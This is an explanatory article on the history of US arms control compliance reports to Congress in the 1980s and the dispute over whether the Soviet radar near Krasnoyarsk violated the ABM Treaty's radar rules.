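# Arms Control Compliance Reports to Congress and the Krasnoyarsk Radar Dispute

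## What did the ABM Treaty forbid, and who judged whether it was kept?

In an arms control compliance report, the president of the United States tells Congress whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. Congress first demanded these reports in the 1980s, and they are now annual. Each contains findings, which are judgements on single issues, graded in terms such as "violation" or "probable violation". The best-known finding concerned a very large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Reagan administration concluded that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. The Soviet government denied this for about six years before admitting it in 1989.

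The dispute was about the treaty's rules on radars. Those rules came from a bargain in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain vulnerable to each other's missiles.

### Why the two powers limited their defences

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is meant to shoot down nuclear warheads before they land. The Soviet Union began building one around Moscow in 1962–63. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002), it had 64 interceptors by about 1970, and its designers had planned for an attack by only six to eight intercontinental missiles. That number was plausible when they conceived the system in 1959 but far too low ten years later. The United States followed in 1969 with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites.

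Neither system could have done much against a full-scale attack. The worry was that if both sides covered their whole territory with interceptors, each would want more missiles, with several warheads apiece, to get through, and the extra warheads would then create pressure for more interceptors (Burr, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, 2001). Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, made this case to members of Congress in June 1972, arguing that a limit on defences closed off one dangerous competition and also weakened the incentive to keep adding offensive missiles.

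American motives for limiting ABM systems were mixed. In 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban was "probably not in our interest", because it would make a Soviet retaliatory strike more effective. But Congress had little enthusiasm for the Safeguard ABM programme. The Senate split evenly on it in August 1969, and the vice president broke the tie. Nixon and Kissinger eventually used the programme as a bargaining chip, and according to Burr, the momentum towards a strict limit was irresistible by mid-1971.

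Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May 1972, and it entered into force that October. It lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### The rules on radars

Under Article I, the treaty's basic promise, each side undertook not to deploy ABM systems to defend the territory of its country "and not to provide a base for such a defense". Article III made small exceptions for two areas on each side, one around the national capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one.

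The Department of State (1972), explaining the treaty to Nixon article by article, took the word "base" in Article I to cover ABM radars and also radars built for some other purpose, if they were good enough to support a nationwide defence. On this reading, a country could break Article I without deploying any more interceptors.

The treaty limited radars so closely because they were the slowest part of an ABM system to build. A system of that period consisted of interceptors, launchers and radars. A government could make interceptors in factories and store them out of sight, but a radar able to run a missile defence was the size of a large building and took years to put up. Each side feared what arms controllers call breakout, in which the other side does the slow preparatory work while the treaty is in force, then leaves the treaty and quickly deploys the rest. If nobody may build the slowest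 part in advance, breakout takes years, which gives the other side time to respond. *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a 1988 memorandum to the secretary of state from the American arms control advisers Nitze and Timbie, described this as the motive for the treaty's radar limits and said that both sides had recognised in 1972 that large radars were the "long lead time items".

The negotiators could not ban all large radars, because both countries needed them for purposes other than missile defense. The type at issue is the large phased-array radar, which steers its beam electronically instead of turning a dish, and so can follow many objects at once. This is useful for guiding interceptors to warheads (battle management), but equally useful for early warning of an attack, tracking satellites, and watching the other side's missile tests. These jobs also overlap. In Moscow's missile defense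 system, as the Union of Concerned Scientists describes it, early-warning radars at the edge of the country first detected incoming missiles, and a separate radar near the capital handled long-range tracking and battle management.

The negotiators regulated the location and direction of early-warning radars. In Article VI(b) each side promised not to deploy new ones "except at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A coastal radar facing out to sea can detect incoming warheads, but it loses them once they pass over it, when a defence of the interior would need to track them. The Department of State said the rule was meant to minimise the chance that early-warning radars could help to defend points inland. If the same radar were deep in the interior, much of its coverage would lie over the country's own territory.

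Article VI(b) applies to early-warning radars of any design or size. Nitze and Timbie pointed out that it does not mention phased arrays. It also does not specify how far from the border a site can be and still count as on the "periphery", or what angles count as facing "outward".

The last rule is a cap on size. On the day of signature the heads of the two delegations initialled a set of interpretations, which appear in the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). In the one labelled F, the two sides agreed not to deploy phased-array radars whose "potential" exceeded three million, where

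potential = mean emitted power (in watts) × antenna area (in square metres).

The limit on phased-array radars in Agreed Statement F came from the smaller of the two radars that the United States was building at its Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Above that level, in the Department of State's view, a phased array had an "inherent capacity for ABM use" even if its owner had built it for air defence or air traffic control. But the statement allowed larger phased arrays at the permitted ABM sites and on test ranges, and for early warning if they complied with Article VI. It also allowed them anywhere, facing in any direction, if their purpose was to track objects in outer space or to help verify agreements.

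### What the cap does and does not settle

Take an imaginary radar with a square antenna 40 metres on a side. Its area is 1,600 square metres, so it reaches the cap at

3,000,000 ÷ 1,600 = 1,875 watts

of mean power, roughly what an electric kettle draws. (Mean power is the average over the radar's pulses and the gaps between them, so the pulses themselves are much stronger.)

Nobody builds a radar that size to run on so little. When a radar has to sweep a given area of sky in a given time, the range at which it can detect an object of a given size grows with the fourth root of its potential:

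range ∝ (power × area)^(1/4).

A radar therefore needs sixteen times the potential to double its range. With 100 kilowatts of power, the same hypothetical antenna would have a potential of 160 million, about 53 times the cap, but its range would be only about 2.7 times that of a radar at the cap. An early-warning radar has to detect small warheads thousands of kilometres away, so any effective one needs a potential far above three million.

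The cap was therefore good at catching mid-sized radars that might have been passed off as ordinary air-defence equipment. It did little to settle disputes over very large radars, which obviously exceeded it. Those disputes were about which exception applied, and that depended on the radar's purpose, site and direction. An inland early-warning radar violated Article VI(b) and, because it lost the exception, Agreed Statement F as well, but an inland space-tracking radar of the same size was legal.

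The treaty's distinction between early-warning radars and satellite-tracking radars was hard to apply. A long-range warhead spends most of its flight coasting through space, much as a satellite does, so a radar that can track one can often track the other. The negotiators did not write down a test for telling the two kinds of radar apart. Anyone trying to show that a radar was for early warning had to argue from its design and orientation, and its owner could always reply that it was for tracking satellites, as the Soviet Union did about Krasnoyarsk.

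The treaty's wording also left unclear whether an unfinished early-warning radar could violate it. Article II counts ABM launchers, interceptors and radars as such while they are still "under construction", but it has no equivalent line for early-warning radars, which the parties only promised not to "deploy". The rule's purpose suggests that an unfinished radar could be a violation. The point of watching radars was to get years of notice, and a country that waited until the radar was switched on would have lost them.

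### Who checked, and who decided

People often confuse treaty verification with compliance. Verification is collecting and judging evidence of what the other side is doing, and compliance is whether that conduct is consistent with what it promised. Good verification can leave compliance in dispute, because two governments can look at the same photograph of a building and disagree about how the treaty applies to it.

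The ABM Treaty relied on "national technical means" for verification, meaning each country's own satellites, radars and listening posts. It gave neither side a right to send inspectors. In Article XII each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring, which, as the Department of State noted, ruled out tampering with a satellite in orbit. Each also promised not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification, though neither had to change its existing construction practices. Satellite monitoring suited radars fairly well, because a satellite can photograph a huge, fixed building repeatedly over the years it takes to finish, and the photographs show where it is and which way it faces. A radar's purpose is harder to determine from photographs, and an unfinished radar emits no signals to intercept.

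The treaty provided for a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, to consider questions of compliance. The two governments set it up in December 1972 by a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972), under which each appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The two teams were to meet at least twice a year, normally in Geneva, and either commissioner could ask for an extra session. The Department of State expected one side to raise a question based on what its satellites and other sensors had detected, and the other could voluntarily supply information to clear the matter up.

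The Standing Consultative Commission had no neutral members and no power to issue rulings. Under its regulations, the two commissioners took turns in the chair, and neither could make the proceedings public without the other's consent. This secrecy made it easier for a government to admit a mistake or quietly stop a disputed activity, but it also meant that legislators and the public learned about disputes largely from what their own government chose to tell them.

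Within those limits the commission was useful, at least while both sides wanted it to be. Podvig (2000), in *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia*, found that most of the questions the United States raised in the early years concerned ambiguities in the text, and that the two sides dealt with them by working out further agreed statements. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* put on record that phased arrays at or below the three-million cap could stand anywhere if they took no measurements of strategic missiles in flight and served a purpose consistent with the treaty. This approach was sensible for ambiguities, but it worked much less well when one side thought the other had knowingly broken a rule, because the commission could then only keep talking. No court could settle the dispute, so each government judged the other's conduct, and its own, for itself.

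### Violation, political commitment and material breach

Such judgements come in different strengths, and the compliance reports depend on the differences.

A treaty in force is a legal obligation, and Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires the parties to perform it in good faith. A political commitment is a promise that governments make openly without giving it legal force. Compliance reports have dealt with both, so a reader has to check which kind a given "violation" refers to. A unilateral statement is weaker than either. In 1970, for example, the American delegation declared that it would regard stronger anti-aircraft defences around the Soviet early-warning radars as inconsistent with an agreement. The official record lists this declaration as a unilateral statement, so it is evidence of the American position but does not bind the Soviet Union.

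The seriousness of a violation also matters. Article 60 of the convention defines a "material breach" as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow, or the violation of a rule "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose" of the treaty. If one party to a two-country treaty commits a material breach, the other may invoke it as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it generally accepts the text as an authoritative restatement of customary international law, according to NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency.

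The meaning of "essential" is open to argument. In July 1988 Colin Powell, then national security adviser, sent President Reagan a memorandum, *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*, with a staff paper attached that reviews the authorities. The International Law Commission, whose commentary accompanies the convention, held that the breach must be serious but that the provision need not be fundamental to the treaty. An ancillary rule can qualify if it was important in persuading a party to sign. That reading supports the view that the radar rules were essential, since Article VI is plainly ancillary to the ban in Article I and yet provides the warning time on which the ban depends.

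According to the same paper, once the United States had declared a violation, it could take any countermeasures that stayed within the treaty's limits. To exceed those limits, it first had to declare a material breach, and Reagan's advisers split over whether to do so. Article XV also allowed either side to withdraw on six months' notice, without accusing the other of a violation, if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

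Delay also carried a legal risk. Under Article 45 of the Vienna Convention, a state that knows the facts of a breach can lose the right to end or suspend the treaty over that breach if its conduct shows that it acquiesced in keeping the treaty in force. A government that wanted to stay in the treaty for the time being but keep the option of acting later therefore had good reason to put its complaint on record and keep repeating it.

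## Why did Congress start to require compliance reports, and what did the first ones say?

Well before 1983, Congress asked about the complaints that the American and Soviet governments were discussing in private. In February 1978, at the request of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency summarized the charges against Moscow under the agreements from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which were the ABM Treaty and a temporary limit on offensive missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* says the summary was meant to reassure critics who feared that President Carter would take risks with verification to get a second treaty, SALT II.

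This did not reassure conservative senators. Steve Symms, an Idaho Republican, was especially persistent. The Congressional Record's index entry *Symms, Steven D. (a Senator from Idaho)* shows that he put a fourteen-page article on Soviet violations into the Record in March 1983 and kept adding press and journal pieces on the subject for the rest of the year. He and his allies were already raising the subject when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983, killing all 269 people on board.

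### Two votes in one week

Congress responded with a joint resolution condemning the Soviet Union. Jesse Helms, a Republican from North Carolina, tried to attach a list of demands to it, and the Senate dealt with them one by one on 15 September. According to Voteview's roll-call record *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 237* (1983), the third demand was for the president to report on Soviet compliance with the "letter and spirit" of every arms control agreement to which the Soviet Union was a party. It was a "sense of the Congress" clause, which states an opinion and has no legal force. Howard Baker, the Republican majority leader, moved to table it, which would kill it without a vote on its merits, and the motion passed 50 to 45.

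Baker's other motions that day mostly passed more easily. The Senate voted 82 to 14, in Voteview's *Vote 238*, to drop a clause tying the success of nuclear arms talks to Soviet conduct elsewhere. The next closest vote, after the one on the compliance clause, was 52 to 43, in Voteview's *Vote 241*, on barring imports made with forced labour. The resolution then passed 95 to 0.

A week later, on 22 September, the Senate voted 93 to 0 to demand a compliance report. The result changed mainly because the demand was attached to a different bill, as very little had happened in between to change anyone's view of Soviet behaviour. A column in the New York Post, *Senate Wants Him to Bare Kremlin's SALT Violations* (1983), explained that the White House had arranged a deal between the parties to accept no amendments to the airliner resolution. Many of the 50 senators who voted to table the first demand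 were therefore probably protecting the deal, though Republicans were surprised by how many liberal Democrats were willing to break it. Helms and his ally James McClure of Idaho had been behind the first attempt. The second amendment was attached to the State Department's authorisation bill, which the deal did not cover.

To explain why liberals joined, the column quotes only George Mitchell of Maine, a respected liberal Democrat, who said the matter "has gone far beyond slogans". The other reasons are inferences, though fairly easy ones. Asking for a report committed nobody to a conclusion. Democrats had also been looking into the subject themselves. *Dangerous Stalemate* (Pell, Long and colleagues, 1983) reported on a visit that eight Democratic senators had made to the Soviet Union in August, and the Senate ordered it printed on the day of the 93–0 vote. Senators who wanted more treaties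 also had a reason to get the charges into the open, since any new treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate and rumours of cheating would reduce its support. And three weeks after the airliner was shot down, few senators probably wanted to explain a vote against asking for a report.

### Whom the mandate helped

The column's main claim was that the vote gave Ronald Reagan something he already wanted. By its account, he had been ready several times to publicly accuse the Soviet Union of cheating, but his advisers talked him out of it each time. His diplomatic advisers expected an accusation to ruin the arms talks, and his political advisers worried that it would revive his "Attila the Hun" image. The unanimous vote allowed him to overrule both groups while appearing to obey Congress.

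Some of this is guesswork by sympathetic columnists. Their best evidence of what Reagan wanted was a letter of 12 September in which he told a friend that he had a "screwdriver in hand" and there were screws to tighten. But the friend had complained about the mild American response to the airliner, and the lines the columnists printed do not mention arms control. Their account of the preparations is more reliable. They reported that a high-level verification panel had existed since April under the national security adviser, William Clark, and that his staff had already finished a study of suspected violations, including the Siberian radar. The administration therefore had most of a report ready before Congress asked for one.

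In 1983, Congress told the president to send it a report on "the compliance or noncompliance of the Soviet Union" with existing agreements. The requirement was one sentence in section 5 of *Public Law 98-202*, which mainly renewed the budget of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. It covered only one report and had no deadline. Reagan signed the law on 2 December 1983 and sent the report 52 days later.

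### The report of 23 January 1984

The Reagan Library (1984) has the message to Congress and the accompanying fact sheet. An interagency Arms Control Verification Committee, chaired by the national security adviser, produced the report. It covered seven issues, and for each one the fact sheet gives the legal status of the agreement, the obligation, the issue, and the finding, in that order. Stating the obligation separately was useful because readers who doubted the evidence could still see which rule was at stake.

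| Issue | Agreement, and kind of obligation | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and toxin weapons, and chemical weapons used in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan | Biological Weapons Convention and Geneva Protocol: legal | "repeatedly violated" |
| Poor advance notice of the 1981 military exercise Zapad-81 | Helsinki Final Act: political | "violated" |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | ABM Treaty: legal | "almost certainly constitutes a violation" |
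| Encrypted radio data from missile tests | SALT II: legal before 1981, then political | "a violation" |
| SS-X-25 missile | SALT II: political | "probable violation" of the limit on new types; a violation of another rule if the missile was not new |
| SS-16 missiles at Plesetsk | SALT II: legal before 1981, then political | "probable violation" |
| Underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Threshold Test Ban Treaty: legal | "likely violation" |

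Only two of the seven issues, the biological and chemical weapons and the radar, fell under treaties in force. The Helsinki Final Act was not a treaty, and the United States had signed but not ratified the other two agreements. The administration applied to these two the rule that a state which has signed a treaty must not "defeat the object and purpose" of it while ratification is pending. In 1981 the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II, so the legal duty lapsed, leaving only the two governments' statements that they would respect its terms. Encrypting missile data, which had violated a legal duty in 1980, therefore broke only a political promise in 1982.

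The grades run from plain "violation" through "almost certainly" to "probable" and "likely". The fact sheet does not define these words or give numbers for them, so it is unclear whether "probable" was meant to be stronger than "likely". A single grade also covers two kinds of doubt, about the facts and about how the rule applies to them. The doubt about the nuclear tests was factual, because American experts could only estimate the size of an explosion from a distance. The two sides had also agreed to overlook one or two slight, unintended excesses a year, so a single test measured at a little over 150 kilotons would not have proved a violation. The doubt about the radar concerned its purpose.

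The committee could charge a violation over the SS-X-25 without settling whether it was a new type of missile. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile, and the Soviet Union had already named the SS-X-24 as its choice. A missile counted as new if it differed from an older one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards a target), or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. Moscow denied that the SS-X-25 was new. But for an existing type with one warhead, SALT II required the re-entry vehicle, the part carrying the warhead, to weigh at least half the throw-weight. If a missile could throw 1,000 kilograms and its single re-entry vehicle weighed only 400, its owner could quickly add a second. The committee could therefore argue that the SS-X-25 broke either the limit on new types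 or the weight rule, although the weight charge rested on the one test for which the Americans had data.

In his message, Reagan promised to keep pressing Moscow through diplomatic channels and to keep observing American commitments. One senator had the report printed in the Congressional Record, along with his own analysis of recent Soviet accusations that the United States had violated SALT.

### The advisory committee's study

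The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan group of outsiders who advised the president, had already finished a harsher, secret study in November 1983, called *A Quarter Century of Soviet Compliance Practices Under Arms Control Commitments: 1958–1983*. Congress found out about the study and wanted it. A White House folder at the Reagan Library, *Arms Control and Disarmament, General Advisory Committee on*, holds pages of the House debate, drafts and press cuttings about the episode.

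On 31 May 1984 Jim Courter, a Republican from New Jersey, offered an amendment to the defence authorisation bill requiring the president to hand over the study, with a public version to follow. Norm Dicks, a Democrat from Washington state, asked whether the purpose was to undercut existing agreements, and pointed out that the Standing Consultative Commission already existed to work out such disputes in secret. Courter replied that the study might well show that the Soviet Union had kept some agreements, and that successive administrations had been reluctant to discuss the subject. Leaders from both parties on the committee in charge of the bill accepted his amendment.

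Administration officials argued for months over whether to release the study. A Washington Post article says that State Department officials wanted it kept secret because they feared its unproved allegations would anger Moscow, while Pentagon officials wanted it released because they thought it proved the need for strict verification. The White House held it back during the Soviet foreign minister's visit in September and sent it to Congress on 10 October 1984.

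The Post counted 17 incidents since 1961 in the public summary. The committee classed nine as violations, two as probable violations, four as breaches of commitments and two as circumventions, and it listed another 15 areas of suspicion. Several of the incidents had little to do with the strategic balance, such as sending aircraft carriers through the Turkish Straits, which the committee thought broke a 1936 convention. The committee concluded that Soviet conduct showed a "pattern" of seeking military advantage by selectively disregarding agreements.

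Reagan distanced himself from the study in his covering letter, telling Congress that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved its methods or conclusions (Reagan Library, 1984). The January findings, by contrast, had come through a committee of the agencies that would have to defend them. Without that process, the study could look for patterns more freely, but it was less authoritative as a statement of the government's judgement. Later presidential reports nevertheless listed it as part of their own series.

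### How one report became a yearly duty

The same defence bill led to more requests. The members of both houses who settled its final text asked for a further report by 1 December 1984. The reporting had begun as a response to an airliner, but according to a summary in the White House folder, the members wanted these findings in hand when Congress voted on whether to release money for the MX, a new American intercontinental missile.

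Reagan sent Congress a new report on 1 February 1985. According to his message (Reagan Library, 1985), the government now called the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, where it had earlier said "almost certainly" a violation. It also raised its finding on the SS-X-25, as a second new type of missile, to a violation. The report added a violation of the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders, and a probable violation of the ABM Treaty through testing air-defence and missile-defence equipment at the same time. It judged the evidence on mobile ABM components "ambiguous". It also found the Soviet Union in compliance with SALT I on two points, the reuse of dismantled missile sites and the conversion of dismantled submarines, whereas the January 1984 report had contained no findings of compliance.

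Congress then made the duty permanent in two laws, both recorded in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. Section 703 of Public Law 99-93, of 16 August 1985, required reports on adherence to and compliance with arms control agreements. Section 1002 of Public Law 99-145, the defence authorisation of 8 November 1985, required an annual report on Soviet compliance alone.

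The two laws led to two different documents. Under the August law, Reagan (1986) sent a report on 31 January that covered the United States as well as other countries. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had prepared it with the State, Defense and Energy departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the director of central intelligence. His letter covered American compliance in one sentence, saying that the United States "has been and remains in compliance" with all its obligations and commitments. The report under the November law was the one that made news. Congress has since replaced both provisions, but the idea that the government should also report on its own compliance comes from the August law.

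The first report under the November law went to Congress on 23 December 1985. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House*, Reagan promised detailed classified briefings early in the new year. The report declared "a pattern of Soviet noncompliance", a phrase close to the advisory committee's. It also made findings on two ABM issues that his February message had not mentioned: whether the Soviet Union could reload its ABM launchers quickly, and whether its newer air-defence missiles could also shoot down warheads. The Los Angeles Times, in *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. 'Song, Dance'*, counted nine specific allegations and quoted the Soviet news agency Tass, which dismissed them as "hackneyed inventions" unsupported by concrete facts.

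The preparation of the March 1987 report is unusually well documented because the State Department has published *National Security Decision Directive 260*, the order by which Reagan approved it. By then he had stopped observing the SALT limits, giving Soviet violations as his main reason, so the body of the report no longer included the SALT II findings. The directive describes a classified version that covered every issue the committee had analysed and a public version that left out anything the United States had not yet raised with Moscow.

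By now the ABM findings were more finely graded, and odder. The directive calls the evidence on air-defence missiles "insufficient to assess compliance". On testing air-defence and ABM equipment together, it says that the evidence is insufficient for a full assessment, then two sentences later that the Soviet Union "probably has violated" the ban. Yet all six ABM findings, including the two that call the evidence ambiguous, carry the same warning that the Soviet Union may be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory. The warning is reasonable in that several doubtful activities can point to the same conclusion. But the treaty forbade a "base" for such a defence, and "may be preparing" leaves unclear whether the Soviet Union had broken that rule.

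The next report came nine months later, in December 1987. In his *Letter to the Speaker of the House of Representatives*, Reagan (1987) added one violation. American observers had seen parts of an ABM radar and a van belonging to an ABM system at an electronics plant in Gomel, about 550 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Gomel was neither the permitted ABM site nor a test range. The report conceded that the equipment was probably not there to defend Gomel. It dropped the complaint about military exercises because a newer European agreement had replaced the Helsinki rules and the Soviet Union was meeting the new ones. It also noted that the House had voted 416 to 0 in May that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation.

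According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, the 1988 report had some better news. The Soviet Union had fixed several problems that American diplomats raised under the new Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, though without admitting any violations.

### Was it a good idea to publish?

Courter argued that Congress needed the reports because its members voted on missiles and treaties and could hardly debate either without knowing how earlier agreements had fared. The MX request supports his argument, because if Soviet cheating was a reason to buy the missile, Congress needed to see the evidence before it voted on the money.

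The advisory committee went further and called "near total reliance on secret diplomacy" largely ineffective. The January 1984 fact sheet gives this some support, since the United States had raised all seven issues with Moscow and the Soviet Union had neither met basic U.S. concerns nor stopped the activities. The committee had weaker evidence that publicity worked better. It suggested that public charges about toxic weapons in Afghanistan "may have" helped to limit their use, but this was a guess that depended on the charges being true. Publishing the reports did not bring quick results either. In December 1987, after almost four years of reports, Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had still not corrected its noncompliance.

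The first argument against public reports is Dicks's point about secrecy, since a public accusation makes it more humiliating to back down. This is a serious argument, but the public reports weakened it somewhat by keeping to complaints that Moscow had already heard in private. The State Department's larger fear, that public charges would wreck the arms talks, turned out to be exaggerated. The talks might have gone better without the reports, but new negotiations opened in March 1985, a month after the report that declared the radar a violation, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty six days after the December 1987 report.

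The harder objection is that the mandate turned ambiguous intelligence into public charges that readers could not check, because the evidence stayed in the classified version. Tass could say that there were no concrete facts, and ordinary newspaper readers could not tell whether this was true. Defenders could answer that members of Congress had access to the classified version, and that the grades told everyone else how much doubt remained. The first point is good, but the second depends on people respecting the grades, and some of the reports' keenest readers did not. Symms (1985), in his *Letter from Steve Symms to the President*, wrote of "32 Soviet SALT violations" that Reagan had "officially confirmed" to Congress. Reagan's message of February 1985 had listed eight violations and three probable or likely ones across all agreements.

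The administration also had a political interest in its findings. Under the 1987 directive, the purposes of briefing the public and Congress included keeping up pressure on Moscow and building support for American responses. These were legitimate aims, but they gave the government little reason to withdraw a charge. The yearly cycle made this worse, because each report started from the last one's findings and mostly reaffirmed them. In the directive, the government said that its studies over the past year of reported toxin attacks in Asia "have so far had no positive results" and concluded that there was "therefore" no basis for amending its earlier finding of a violation.

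## How was it established that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the treaty?

Satellites could photograph the radar year after year, whereas evidence of toxin attacks in a distant war was hard to collect and harder to check. The two governments disagreed about the radar's purpose, but never seriously about its size, its position or the direction it faced.

The radar stood near Abalakovo, a small town north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, so American intelligence reports call it the Abalakovo radar. Russian specialists often name it after the nearby town of Yeniseysk, while politicians and newspapers came to call it the Krasnoyarsk radar.

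### What the satellites saw

An American satellite first photographed the radar in July 1983. *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR*, a secret report by the US government's National Photographic Interpretation Center that has since been declassified, dates from January 1984, the month Reagan sent Congress the first compliance report. It describes separate transmitter and receiver buildings 840 metres apart. In the first photographs, radiating modules already covered about three-quarters of the transmitter's antenna. The analysts compared this with the progress of two similar radars and estimated that construction had been under way for two to two and a half years. They thought the exterior could be complete by 1986.

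The treaty's radar limits were meant to give years of notice of a breakout, and the United States had lost at least two of those years before it found the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, from March 1985, attributed the delay to cloudy weather and the long Arctic night. Cloud is the better explanation. The site is at about 58 degrees north, where the sun rises every day even in winter, and according to the January report, cloud hid the receiver building in the first photographs. The Americans still found the radar years before it could have worked.

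The photographs showed that the site was about 760 kilometres north of the nearest border, with Mongolia. The antennas faced 40 degrees east of north, away from that border and across eastern Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* puts the radar almost 3,000 miles (about 4,800 kilometres) from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. Article VI(b) did not define "periphery" or "outward", but if this was an early-warning radar, it failed both conditions on any sensible reading.

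The news leaked almost at once. By 5 August 1983, the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) had criticized the administration for being "strangely silent" about the photographs. But people outside the government had to take the satellite evidence on trust for nearly four years. In April 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987), *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture from a Swedish company that sold commercial satellite images, and it appeared to confirm the American account. The picture showed only where the radar was and what it looked like, but it let the public check part of the charge for the first time without relying on American intelligence.

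### The family resemblance

The first evidence that the Krasnoyarsk radar was an early-warning radar was its design. The interpreters had already found four radars of the same general type, at Pechora in the north, Lyaki in Azerbaijan, Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan and Mishelevka near Irkutsk. Its receiver building had the same dimensions as the finished ones, about 86 metres high and 95 metres long. Its transmitter was shorter than those at Pechora and Lyaki (37 metres against 56), but it matched the one at Sary-Shagan.

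The interpreters relied most on how far the antennas leaned back. A phased array cannot swing its beam very far from straight ahead, and 45 degrees or so is a reasonable limit. An antenna that leans back 20 degrees therefore covers the sky from the horizon up to about

20 + 45 = 65 degrees.

This suits a radar designed to detect warheads as they come over the horizon. A satellite may pass straight overhead, so the Soviet radars that mainly tracked satellites combined antennas at several angles. The tilts in the table are those the interpreters reported, and the wavelengths come from Podvig (2002), *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*. "Hen House", "Dog House" and "Cat House" are Western nicknames.

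| Radar | Main job | Antenna tilt | Wavelength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk | disputed | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Pechora and Lyaki | early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, early-warning type | early warning | 20° | 1.5–2 m |
| Hen House, satellite-tracking type | tracking satellites | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | 1.5–2 m |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | battle management | 25° | about 0.1 m |
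| Pushkino, near Moscow | guiding interceptors | 30°, on four faces | about 0.01 m |

The interpreters concluded that the radar was for early warning, like its predecessors. It also covered the north-eastern approach to the country, the only one the existing radars did not cover.

This argument relies on the radar's similarity to others, so its strength depends on how sure one is about those radars. Fortunately for the Americans, the Soviet side had itself identified other radars of this design as early-warning radars. But the design showed only what the radar could do, and the treaty's exceptions depended on its purpose.

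### The claim that it tracked objects in space

*Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) describes how the Soviet Union answered the charge in the confidential Standing Consultative Commission, based on a leaked copy of the secret version of the 1984 compliance report. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, asked for construction to stop until the two sides had settled the matter. His Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, refused and called the charge "groundless".

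Starodubov said the radar was specifically for tracking objects in outer space. He said it would follow the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft and help verify that both sides were keeping their obligations in space. His explanation appears to draw on the treaty papers, because space tracking and verification were the two uses for which Agreed Statement F allowed a large phased-array radar anywhere.

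Ellis based his reply on the radar's location and field of view. Soviet manned spacecraft took off from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, and Plesetsk, the other launch site that Starodubov named, is in north-west Russia. Both sites are well to the west of Krasnoyarsk, although Gertz's article places them to the east. The radar faced away from Tyuratam, and Plesetsk was also outside its field of view. American analysts calculated that it could not watch spacecraft taking off, entering orbit or landing. They also found that it would not improve existing Soviet coverage even of launches inclined at up to 70 degrees to the equator. Ellis added that it could not make any meaningful contribution to checking whether the United States was keeping its agreements.

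The Soviet claim that the radar was for space surveillance had some basis. Podvig writes that the 1972 Soviet plan for an integrated early-warning system also assigned space surveillance to the early-warning radars, and that the Krasnoyarsk radar would "certainly" have done this work too. But if a secondary use had been enough, any early-warning radar could have claimed the exception for space-surveillance radars, and Article VI(b) would have had no effect. Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union hoped to avoid the treaty problem by classifying the radar as a space-surveillance one, but that it should have counted as an early-warning radar because it was of the same type as those at Pechora and in Azerbaijan.

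The Americans compared each space-tracking mission that Starodubov had offered with the radar's position and direction, and found that the radar would be bad at all of them. This does not strictly prove what the radar was for, since governments sometimes build equipment that does its job badly. But early warning explained the radar's position, direction and tilt, as well as the gap in coverage, while space tracking explained none of them well. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that even many critics of Reagan's arms control policy accepted the charge.

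### Was it also meant to run a missile defence?

The first claim often came with a second, more alarming one, that the radar was for battle management as part of a nationwide missile defence. *Soviet ABM Breakout*, a press article published within months of the discovery, simply called it a new ABM radar and noted that it was near Soviet intercontinental missile fields. In March 1985 the Los Angeles Times reported, without attribution, that the radar would be able to direct interceptors and assess whether they had hit.

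The claim that Krasnoyarsk was a misplaced early-warning radar and the claim that it was built for battle management need separate evidence. A misplaced early-warning radar broke the treaty whether or not anyone planned to use it for missile defence. A battle-management radar would have been a much worse violation, since it would have meant that the Soviet Union was preparing to abandon the treaty's central bargain. It would also have removed the doubt about whether an unfinished radar could break the treaty, since there was no such doubt about ABM radars.

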